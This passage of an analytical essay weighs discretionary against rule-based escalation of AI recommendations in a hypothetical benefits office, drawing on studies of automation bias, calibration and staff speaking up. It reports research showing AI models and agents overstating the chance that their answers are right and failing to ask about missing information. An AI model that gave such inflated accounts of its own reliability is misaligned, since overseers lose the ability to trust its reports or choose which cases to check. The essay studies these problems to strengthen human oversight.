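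Language models tend to be overconfident, most of all on hard questions. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested eleven models on six sets of questions. Average confidence was 88% and accuracy 79%, although higher confidence generally went with higher accuracy. On some easy questions the models were underconfident. On the hardest version of one task, guessing a person's age at death to within a year, their average confidence was 34%, but the real chance of being right was just under 10%. Newer models have since replaced these eleven, and those of the eleven built for step-by-step reasoning were already much better calibrated than the rest on that task.

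Other studies have found confidence scores that don't even rank answers well. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models gave similar confidence to their right and wrong answers, and were more confident in an answer presented as their own than in one presented as the user's. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study of six frontier models, found that for five of them, stated confidence either was unrelated to whether the answer was correct or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. The study used a single, rather odd task, but a benefits office may not know in advance whether its own task has the same problem.

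AI agents do worse, perhaps because a long task offers more chances to go wrong. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 programming tasks, then asked a separate run of the same model how likely each solution was to be correct:

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
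| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The last column shows the more serious problem. Kaddour and colleagues could remove nearly all of GPT-5.2 Codex's calibration error by rescaling its estimates, but rescaling doesn't change the order of the estimates, which was little better than chance. They warn that automatically accepting solutions with high estimates is dangerous if the estimates are poor. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that GPT-5.1's confidence exceeded its success rate in all five tests, with calibration errors of 24 to 66 percentage points.

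Better methods of estimating confidence help somewhat. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing model to look for bugs instead of asking whether the solution was correct, the share of failed solutions that it confidently predicted would succeed fell from 72% to 45%. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), from Salesforce AI Research, uses signals from every stage of the agent's work and reports better calibration and ranking than earlier methods on eight tests. Both approaches replace the model's first assessment of its own work with a separate check.

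Research mathematics is an extreme test of unfamiliar cases. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open geometry problems that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. Its average estimate was 62% on the 87 problems that remained after an audit, but it solved only nine (10%). Its ranking of the problems was still useful, with an AUROC of 0.71, and the 17 problems with the highest estimates included four of the nine it solved. The AUROC is rough because there were so few successes, but it suggests that a score can help to order cases even when its percentages are far too high. An office that applied a 2.5% limit to such scores would escalate far too few cases, while one that escalated the 60 riskiest would benefit somewhat.

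An agent can also select cases by stopping to ask a person. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured essential information in 300 programming and database tasks and let agents question a simulated colleague. The agents completed 75% to 89% of the tasks when given all the information, but only 4% to 24% when they had to notice the gaps themselves. On the database tasks, GPT-5.4's questions covered only 23% of the gaps and Claude Opus 4.6's covered 61%, and nearly half of each model's questions were irrelevant. The skill seems trainable. After Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for well-aimed questions, it asked better ones and completed more tasks, including in the field it had not been trained on.

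Agents are much better at following a rule about when to ask than at deciding for themselves. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 situations in which an agent might act or check with the user first. All ten stopped to ask less often when carrying out a task than when judging a proposed action, and for one model the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. But when three of the models were given a written policy that settled the answer, they followed it with at least 97% accuracy. This favours giving the software an explicit list of triggers to apply alongside its own score. Under the payslip rule, the software would then escalate the cook's claim even if it were 99% confident in refusing it.

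That combination still misses confident errors that no rule describes. Reviewing a random sample of the claims the software rates as safest would catch some of these errors, though slowly. It would also give the office fresh cases for recalibrating the scores. Without the sample, the panel would see only claims the software had already marked as doubtful.

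## Whether staff notice that an AI output is wrong

Suppose the benefits software recommends, with 99% confidence, refusing the cook's claim, and no trigger on the office's list applies. The claim will reach the panel only if the caseworker notices that something is wrong. Under discretionary escalation, that is true of every case. The Allegheny staff often investigated families whose scores were too low, but nobody knows whether they noticed the fault. Experiments can test more directly whether people notice errors, because the researchers know which outputs are wrong.

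The early experiments used simulated cockpits. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people monitoring a simulated flight did better without an automated aid than with a very reliable but imperfect one. Those with the aid missed events it failed to report, and followed its wrong instructions even when fully reliable instruments contradicted them. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed similar research from aviation, medicine and the military in 2010. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they attributed over-reliance to how people divide limited attention. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites a later meta-analysis of medical studies, in which wrong advice from software made a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely.

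### Doctors given wrong advice

Newer trials use language models, whose fluent explanations may make a wrong answer more believable. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

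Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given some flawed ones scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Their leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. The second group's averages include three cases with sound advice. If that group did as well as the first on those three, its reasoning scores were about 28 points lower on the cases with flawed advice. Using the AI was optional, and about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

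Every doctor in the trial had access to AI, so the trial can't show whether bad advice is worse than none. An earlier randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues also measured clinicians' accuracy without AI. Systematically biased AI predictions reduced accuracy from that baseline to 61.7%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. When the predictions came with explanations, accuracy was 63.9%, an improvement that could have been due to chance.

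Radiologists did much worse in a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had simulated the product. They made its first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
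|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped considerably, but even the most experienced group rated more than half of the mammograms wrongly when the suggestion was wrong.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 dermatology physicians on 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with the sources it cited, and could then revise their own. The system made enough errors that the researchers did not need to plant any. The physicians' overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

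In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician's initial answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 31 of these (64.6%). When they thought that none of the cited sources supported the AI's answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. Still, a benefits office should worry about a recommendation that quotes the cook's real March payslip and the real income limit. Both citations would be accurate, even though the software has mistaken arrears for a pay rise.

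### Rejecting advice without spotting the errors

The European Commission experiment that the EDPS cites suggests that a sceptical workforce is not the solution. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants 12 times, either to hire for an arithmetic task or to lend money to. The applicants were real people who had already done the task or decided how much to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose well.

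About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third had a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Because the fault was a consistent bias rather than a set of planted mistakes, the experiment has no detection rate. It also had no time-pressure condition.

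Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time, according to *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. The paper calls this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. But this general distrust did not filter out the bias. Participants followed the biased system as readily as the fair one. Professionals who worked alone slightly favoured women, while those with the generic system discriminated against them.

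Teachers showed a similar gap between attitude and behaviour. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, who were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade when they believed an AI system had given it. The comparison was with a grade from a human colleague (Dolan, 2026, *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*).

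To notice errors, a caseworker has to doubt wrong recommendations more often than correct ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of four-point errors but only 29% of two-point errors.

At those rates, the benefits office's caseworkers would doubt 22 of the day's 50 wrong recommendations and 95 of the 950 correct ones. If they escalated every doubt, the panel would receive 117 cases, nearly twice what it can review, and fewer than one in five would contain an error. The other 28 wrong recommendations would take effect without anyone doubting them. Caseworkers may well be better or worse than these experts, but with 950 correct recommendations a day, even a modest false-alarm rate would lead to many unnecessary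 escalations.

### Time pressure

Rosbach and colleagues tested how time pressure affected 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells, which helps to determine whether a sample is suitable for genetic testing. Each expert assessed 20 images alone and, after a two-week break, assessed them again with an AI system's estimates. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. The researchers used a working AI system and left its errors in place. Its estimates were highly accurate for about half of the images and often substantially wrong for the rest.

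The AI improved performance overall, but in about 7% of the assisted assessments, an expert moved from the correct side of a 25% cut-off to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. That percentage is based on all assisted assessments, including those where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so it doesn't show what share of AI errors the experts missed.

Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate. The experts seem to have blended the two estimates, giving the AI's nearly as much weight as their own, and more when time was short. If *I* is the expert's own estimate, *A* is the AI's and *w* is the weight on the AI, the final estimate is

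(1 − *w*)*I* + *wA*

Suppose the true figure is 30%, the expert estimates it correctly and the AI outputs 10%. If she gives the AI a weight of 0.4, her final answer is 22%. If time pressure raises the weight to 0.45, it is 21%. Both answers fall on the wrong side of 25%, so the number of errors is the same, but the second is further from the true figure. She may feel that she has only adjusted her estimate a little, not that she has deferred to the AI.

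Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier study in which time limits increased reliance on automation and another in which they reduced it. Pathologists also make this kind of estimate quickly in their normal work. A caseworker under time pressure might skip the payslips altogether and so lack the information she needs to notice the error, which could make the effect larger than it was for these pathologists.

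### Why rarer errors are harder to catch

People searching for a target miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In the classic experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, cutting the share of images that contained a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. One leading explanation is that people who rarely find a target demand more evidence before reporting one and give up searching sooner.

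*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners showed no significant advantage over novices. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, so the average is probably too high.

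These experiments concern people searching images for letters, weapons or tumours, and checking a recommendation against payslips, as a caseworker does, is a rather different task. But if the effect carries over, the trials with doctors may overstate how often staff would notice errors. Half of the recommendations were wrong in the flawed arm of the Pakistani trial, as were 30% of the suggestions in the main part of the mammography study. In the benefits office only 5% are wrong, which is within the 2% to 5% range used in most of the meta-analysis's low-prevalence conditions.

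If the software improved, errors would become rarer still. Suppose its error rate falls from 5% to 1%, and the share of errors that caseworkers notice falls from 44% to 30%. They would then notice 3 of 10 errors a day instead of 22 of 50. Claimants would be much better off, with 7 unnoticed errors a day instead of 28. But caseworkers would check about 333 claims for each error they noticed, compared with 45 before. At some point the office would have to ask whether following a general instruction to stay alert was a sensible use of their day.

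In a trial of AI-assisted lung pathology, the AI displayed a wrong result in only 120 of 5,264 readings, according to *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). Twelve readings met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an erroneous result, which is 0.2% of all readings but 10% of those in which the AI was wrong.

People may also try less hard as the software gets better. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which participants put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. This usually saves time and does little harm, but it means that confident errors get the least scrutiny.

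Adding a second caseworker may help less than it seems. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) points out that people who see the same low rate of targets can develop the same bias, so their mistakes don't cancel out. Two caseworkers who have both seen hundreds of correct recommendations may overlook the same wrong one.

Planting known errors, which the office might do anyway to measure detection, could also help staff notice real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students search for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. Students detected more of the real targets, with almost no false alarms, when the experiment added either 50 displays with known targets or a mixed block in which half the displays had one. In both versions they received feedback on the added displays.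 They took about 8% longer to decide that a display contained no target, and they had a fifth more displays to check.

The benefit was greatest when the planted targets resembled the real ones. If the office plants only payslip errors, caseworkers may get better at spotting those but no better at noticing that the software has confused two claimants with the same name. Discretion has the same weakness here as a written list, because somebody has to think of the failure first.

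### Confidence and accuracy

A rule to escalate whenever you are unsure depends on people feeling less sure when they are wrong, but bad AI advice can make them more confident. In a study by Capraro and colleagues, reported in The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, access to AI advice cut accuracy from 27% to 9% and raised confidence from 30% to 76%. The share of people willing to answer "I don't know" fell from 44% to 3%. These participants were trusting wrong answers, so the figures describe the cases where an office most needs staff to feel unsure, not AI advice in general.

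People can be overconfident without AI too. Gaudeul and colleagues report that the professionals in the European Commission experiment rated their confidence at 3.3 on a four-point scale, yet those who decided alone chose no better than chance. Following the AI would have earned participants more, although this advantage may be overstated because the researchers did not test the models on a separate set of applicants. In the fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they overrated their own information. Overconfidence can therefore lead a caseworker to reject a correct recommendation as well as accept a wrong one.

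Whether staff are asked about their confidence before or after they see the AI's output seems to matter. Rosbach and colleagues report that the pathologists who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied less on the AI, while higher confidence in an assisted estimate went with heavier reliance. Once a caseworker has read the AI's recommendation, her confidence may partly be a result of reading it.

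### Judging first, training and accountability

One remedy is to make staff think before they can accept an output. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment with 199 people. They used cognitive forcing, meaning interface designs that interrupt a quick, automatic response. Some participants had to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. Participants accepted fewer wrong recommendations with these designs than when the interface simply showed an explanation. However, they rated the most effective designs worst, and the benefit went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking.

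Later evidence on having people judge before they see the AI's opinion is less encouraging. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which some doctors received the AI's opinion before giving their own and others received it afterwards. Both groups did better than doctors using conventional resources, so the benefit of AI did not depend on judging first. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians always answered first but still abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers that the AI contradicted.

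Recording a first answer also makes it possible to require escalation whenever that answer differs from the AI's. Such a rule would have sent all 48 of those cases to a reviewer, including the 17 in which the physician later switched to the AI's answer. It would also have sent the 171 cases in which the physician was wrong and the AI was right. Together these are 30% of all decisions. At that rate, the benefits office would send 300 claims a day to a panel that can review 60.

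Judging first also takes time. If working out a claimant's income takes three minutes, doing so for 1,000 claims a day takes 50 hours, almost a third of the twenty caseworkers' combined working time. The office could limit the requirement to refusals or a random sample.

Training takes less staff time over a year, but there is little sign that it is enough. The 20-hour course in the Pakistani trial would take 400 hours of the office's time, and doctors who had completed it still lost 14 points when the advice was flawed. The trial had no untrained group, so they might have lost more without the course. Brief warnings have produced conflicting results. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in a medical setting in which warnings reduced the influence of a biased AI system. In the European Commission experiment, the warning about discrimination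 did not prevent it.

A warning about the particular case may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained doctors diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a red, amber or green rating that the researchers derived from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. Reading a rating takes far less time than making a second diagnosis. The improvement came from telling doctors where to look, which favours signalling possible errors to staff over leaving them to find errors alone. An office could also require staff to escalate every case rated red.

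Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that people made fewer automation errors when researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A manager who counts only closed files holds caseworkers accountable for volume instead. Paying people to be right may not substitute for accountability, as money barely helped in Capraro's study.

To hold a caseworker accountable for accuracy, the office has to find out which of her decisions were wrong. Gaudeul and colleagues report that the professionals in the European Commission experiment complained that they received no feedback on whether their decisions were right. Telling her the result after every claim could backfire, because almost every message would confirm that the software was right. In the experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined, immediate feedback made people more reluctant to report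 rare targets. Summaries after a block of cases had no reliable effect, though all the evidence on summaries came from one publication. A monthly report on her share of the random sample might therefore be safer than a verdict on each file.

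## Whether staff escalate the doubts they have

Suppose the caseworker does notice that the cook's March payslip looks like arrears, but she isn't certain. Under a general permission, she has to decide whether to tell anyone, and most of the drawbacks of doing so fall on her. Writing up the case takes ten minutes, which leaves her one file short of her target. The panel may resent the extra work, and her manager may question her judgement if the recommendation turns out to be right. Most of the benefit of catching a wrong recommendation goes to the cook.

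A rough model shows how much these costs could matter. Let *t* be the cost to her of the time, *b* the cost of being blamed for an unfounded doubt, and *g* what she gains if the panel confirms the error, including the satisfaction of having helped. If *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, escalating is worth it to her when

*pg* > (1 − *p*)*b* + *t*

or equivalently when *p* is greater than (*b* + *t*) / (*b* + *g*). If *g* and *b* are both 2 and *t* is 1, she will escalate only when she is more than 75% sure of an error. The office, if it thinks a wrongful refusal is nine times as bad as wasting the panel's time, wants to hear from her at 10%. These numbers are invented, and the model ignores the risk that someone later blames her for keeping quiet. But it shows how she could stay silent about a great many reasonable doubts without breaking any rule.

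### Nurses who feared crying wolf

Hospital nurses describe similar deterrents to escalating, although no AI output is involved. Fitzgerald, Sears and colleagues (2025), in *We Don't Want to Cry Wolf*, interviewed six nurses at a teaching hospital in Ontario about calling the rapid response team. The hospital displayed its criteria for calling, and the nurses understood that worry about a patient was reason enough to call, but they still hesitated. One said it would be almost embarrassing to call inappropriately. A junior nurse feared the team would arrive and find something she could have managed herself. Others held back because they had heard another emergency announced and assumed the team was busy.

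Nurses could find it harder to call the team when the patient's own doctors said they had the situation under control, because a nurse who called then seemed to be claiming that her assessment was better than theirs. The hospital also announced calls over its loudspeakers, which put people off. One nurse who wanted only to consult the team said that the switchboard operator insisted on a full emergency announcement. A benefits office could create the same problem if caseworkers could reach the panel only through a formal referral copied to their manager.

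The nurses mostly liked the team and found it supportive, so their fears did not necessarily come from bad experiences, and a friendly panel may still receive too few cases. Six volunteers can't show how common these fears are. The interviewer also worked on the hospital's response team, which three of the nurses knew, and this may have made them kinder about the team. Fitzgerald and colleagues did not measure how many calls the nurses failed to make.

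### Departures from the output in deployed systems

Most figures from AI and scoring systems in use are about staff overriding outputs rather than escalating them. They are still relevant because overriding an output also takes time and risks blame.

Advisers in Poland's job centres could override the profiling algorithm's category for a job seeker, but early statistics indicated that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. They mainly lacked time to think each case through, but they also worried about getting in trouble with their supervisors if someone later challenged a decision. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, adds that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category. Most people seem to have thought the software was wrong in more than 1 in 100 cases. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless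 in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed.

Spanish police use software called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported abuse by a partner will suffer more of it. Police protection ranges from occasional discreet checks at the lowest risk levels to an alarm button at the highest. Officers can raise the score by hand, but a 2014 study found that they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) attributes the same figure to officials, and reports that police are trained to overrule the software when the evidence calls for it. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an account of an external audit, also gives 95%. All three figures may come from one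 measurement that is now more than ten years old.

Officers accepted some scores that were far too low. In a judicial review of 98 killings, 55 of the women had scores of negligible or low risk. The review covered only women who had died, so it can't show how often a low score is wrong. About 14% of women with a low-risk score have reported further harm. These figures don't show whether any officer doubted a score and kept quiet.

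### A target of one per cent

The most detailed account of pressure on staff concerns the American insurer UnitedHealth. Its subsidiary NaviHealth used a program called nH Predict to estimate, from a database of six million earlier patients, how many days an older patient would need in a nursing home. Case managers ran the program, assembled the medical records and decided whether to press for more days. A physician reviewer made the final decision, so pressing for more days was close to discretionary escalation and not just an override.

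Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, obtained internal documents that set performance targets for case managers. In 2022, case managers had to keep their patients' stays within 3% of the predicted days. In 2023, the limit fell to less than 1%. NaviHealth calculated this across all of a case manager's patients. Suppose the program predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, and one of them caught pneumonia and needed two extra days. The case manager would have met the 2022 target but missed the 2023 one, unless another patient left early.

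Former employees said they could be disciplined or fired for missing the target, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days. One, Amber Lynch, said NaviHealth fired her for late paperwork and for missing performance goals, including this one. Managers questioned whether employees who repeatedly sought longer stays needed retraining. Staff were also short of time. One case manager had 27 patients on the list, and 40 in a recent week.

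Case managers also had reason to think asking was pointless. Those Ross and Herman interviewed said physician reviewers refused most of their requests. When staff complained about one reviewer, a supervisor replied that the reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". If the benefits panel ignored the caseworker's notes, she would gain little by escalating, even if she were sure of the error.

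UnitedHealth denies that NaviHealth used the program to deny care or gave staff incentives to do so. It says that medical directors make adverse decisions using Medicare's criteria, and that the 1% target was one of several measures and did not apply to any individual patient's care. The reporting relies on documents and a small number of former employees, most of them anonymous. It gives no figure for how often case managers disagreed with the program. The 1% target doesn't show this either, because it was the managers' goal and was measured in days rather than decisions.

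A lawsuit by patients' families may produce better evidence. In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents going back to November 2017 on how care coordinators were evaluated, paid and disciplined (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The court postponed deciding whether nH Predict was used to determine coverage. The case was still under way in late September, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026).

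### Why a low override rate proves little

A 95% acceptance rate does not prove that staff are afraid or inattentive. The benefits software is right 95% of the time, so perfect caseworkers would accept exactly 95% of its recommendations. Caseworkers who rejected 50 recommendations a day at random would have the same acceptance rate, but would catch only two or three of the 50 errors.

Even the number of wrong outputs that reach the panel can mislead. Here are three versions of the benefits office, each of which escalates 8 of its 50 errors:

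| | Staff keep quiet | Staff don't notice | Staff fix errors themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong outputs that staff doubt | 22 | 8 | 22 |
| Escalated | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Corrected without escalation | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Doubted but accepted | 14 | 0 | 0 |

Only the office in the first column has a problem with suppressed doubts. The office in the second column needs better ways to detect errors. The office in the third may be working quite well, although its managers won't learn much about what the software gets wrong.

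Some of the behaviour in the third column occurred in Poland. In *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) used interviews, documents and statistics to study why staff who were critical of the algorithm rarely overrode it. They found that policy and working conditions mattered, but also that staff worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it. Staff had to match a job seeker's account of the main obstacle to finding work with one of 22 preset answers, and a different choice could change the job seeker's category without anyone recording an override. The rate of 1 in 100 therefore probably understates how often staff changed the result the system would otherwise have produced.

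To find suppressed doubts, an organisation needs a record of doubt that doesn't depend on escalation. The benefits office could ask caseworkers to rate their confidence in each recommendation and have an outside researcher compare the ratings with the cases that reached the panel. If a manager could read the ratings, caseworkers who were afraid to escalate would probably hide their doubts there too. Planting known errors among the recommendations would help show which doubts are worth hearing.

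It also helps to compare escalations before and after a change that makes escalating harder, such as when NaviHealth tightened its target from 3% to 1%. If requests for extra days fell at that point while patients were just as ill, the tighter target would be the likely reason. Internal messages can at least establish that staff had doubts. Ross and Herman reviewed some in which NaviHealth staff objected that reviewers had cut off patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. In these cases, the staff had already voiced their doubts by saying that the patients weren't ready to leave, but the reviewers had overruled them.

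### Permission to stop work

Heavy industry has long relied on a similar permission, called stop-work authority, which lets any worker halt a job that looks dangerous. US offshore safety rules adopted in 2013 require oil and gas operators to give everyone on site the authority and responsibility to stop work that creates an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. A few weeks before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon explosion, about 46% of the rig's crew members surveyed felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations, according to *Deep Water* (2011), the presidential commission's report on the disaster. The survey did not measure how often anyone stopped work.

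At Toyota's factories, a worker who sees a problem pulls a cord, and a team leader comes to help while the line keeps moving for a short time. Kazuhiro Mishina's Harvard Business School case study, *Toyota Motor Manufacturing, U.S.A., Inc.* (1992), reports that a worker at the Kentucky plant pulled the cord nearly a dozen times a shift, and that typically one of those pulls stopped the line. Most pulls thus caused little disruption, and they were too frequent for anyone to treat one as an unusual accusation. A car part that doesn't fit is easier to recognise than a mistaken benefit decision, so an office shouldn't expect the same numbers.

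According to Ross and Herman, the executive whom UnitedHealth hired to oversee NaviHealth admired Toyota's methods. Former staff described work that resembled an assembly line, but with no equivalent of the cord that Toyota's workers can pull to report a problem and stop the line.

### Speaking up

Psychological safety is a shared belief that a team is safe for taking interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a colleague. Amy Edmondson studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company for *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999) and found that teams with more psychological safety did more to learn from problems, for example by asking for help. Much of this evidence came from questionnaires, and a team that works well for other reasons may also feel safe.

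*Influence of Surgeon Behavior on Trainee Willingness to Speak Up* (Barzallo Salazar and colleagues, 2014) gives firmer evidence from a randomised trial, though in a simulator. In the trial, 55 medical students assisted in a simulated operation. The surgeon encouraged some of them to speak up and discouraged others, then made a scripted mistake. Of the encouraged students, 82% spoke up, compared with 30% of the discouraged students. Because the researchers assigned students at random, the two groups should have been about equally able to recognise the mistake, so most of the gap probably came from willingness to mention it. Students working with a surgeon for one session are in a different position from caseworkers with years in the job, but the gap is very large for a change that takes the senior person only a sentence or two.

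Training junior staff to speak up may help less. In *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, Raemer and colleagues (2016) put practising anaesthetists in a simulated operation, some of them after a workshop on challenging colleagues. They found no significant difference in speaking up between those who had attended the workshop and those who had not.

### Bad management or a bad rule

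People who favour discretion reply that these failures come from bad management, and that a general permission works when managers want staff to use it. NaviHealth's history supports this view. Former employees said that the algorithm was helpful and that the problem was how the company applied it. They said they had more freedom to depart from its predictions before UnitedHealth bought the company in 2020. Polish job centres used the same system under the same national rules, but in some the computer effectively decided and in others it was only part of the assessment. The Allegheny staff also often departed from their score.

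Several measures seem to make staff more likely to use a permission to escalate. The nurses in Ontario said reassurance after a call made the next one easier, and it helped when charge nurses and managers urged them to call early. Fitzgerald and colleagues also cite a study in which closer administrative oversight of a response team, including training for ward nurses, led to more calls. For the benefits office, this suggests the panel should tell the caseworker what it decided and why, and thank her even when the AI output was correct. The explanation matters as much as the thanks, because reassurance alone could also encourage needless escalations.

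In 2001, Denmark introduced a no-blame rule in aviation by changing its law to give confidentiality and protection from punishment to people who reported safety incidents. Reports from air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year, according to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004). The same law made reporting compulsory, so protection alone can't explain the increase. These were also reports made after the event rather than escalations.

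The evidence for protected time is more indirect. Lack of time was the main reason Polish staff gave the computed category so little thought, and the Toyota cord is quick to pull. In the model above, removing blame would lower the caseworker's threshold from 75% to 50%. Lowering it to the office's 10% would also require reducing the burden on her time by four-fifths, perhaps through a two-minute form and a target that counts an escalated file as a finished one.

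The defenders are probably right that nothing in a general permission makes staff keep quiet. But its effectiveness depends on the current manager's attitude to it, which can change without anyone rewriting the rule. NaviHealth's case managers could still recommend longer stays after the takeover. In the benefits office, a new manager could have much the same effect as that takeover by asking at the Monday meeting why one caseworker escalates so many files.

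## Whether binding rules are followed under workload

Under a binding procedure, the caseworker could tell her new manager that the rule required all those escalations. That answer is less convincing if her colleagues ignore the rule. Researchers have studied compulsory rules on hospital wards and in airline cockpits, though none that were triggered by an AI output. They found that staff broke these rules far more often than they followed them, even though the triggers were observable and mistakes could kill.

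### Missed calls on hospital wards

Many hospitals require nurses to call for help when a patient's chart shows certain readings. *Vital sign assessment and nursing interventions in medical and surgical patients* (Considine, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2023) examined how often nurses did so on 36 wards in Victoria, Australia, in 2016 and 2017. Coloured zones on the charts showed which of three responses a reading required. Each audit covered one patient's records for 24 hours.

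| Response required | Audits with a trigger | Audits with a recorded call |
|---|---|---|
| Ward doctor and senior nurse | 2,403 | 632 (26%) |
| Medical emergency team | 273 | 87 (32%) |
| Cardiac arrest team | 4 | 4 (100%) |

Overall, a call followed in about 27% of the audits with a trigger. A nurse who breaks the rule by not calling can still help the patient, just as a caseworker can correct a wrong recommendation herself. Nurses recorded an action of their own, such as adjusting the oxygen or giving prescribed medicine, in 64% of the audits that required the emergency team and 30% of those that required the ward doctor. Some may also have spoken to a doctor without writing it down. But the rule exists to get a second, more senior opinion, and most of the patients for whom no call was made have no record of one.

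Compliance depended heavily on which reading required the call. At the lowest level, nurses called in 68% of the audits with a high temperature, but in only 7% of those with a low temperature and 7% of those with reduced consciousness, although the call was equally compulsory in all three cases.

The records came from a trial of a programme to improve compliance. For six months, trained facilitators on half the wards helped nurses overcome obstacles to following the policy. The other half received the policy documents and details of free online courses. Six and twelve months later, the two groups did not differ significantly in how often nurses escalated.

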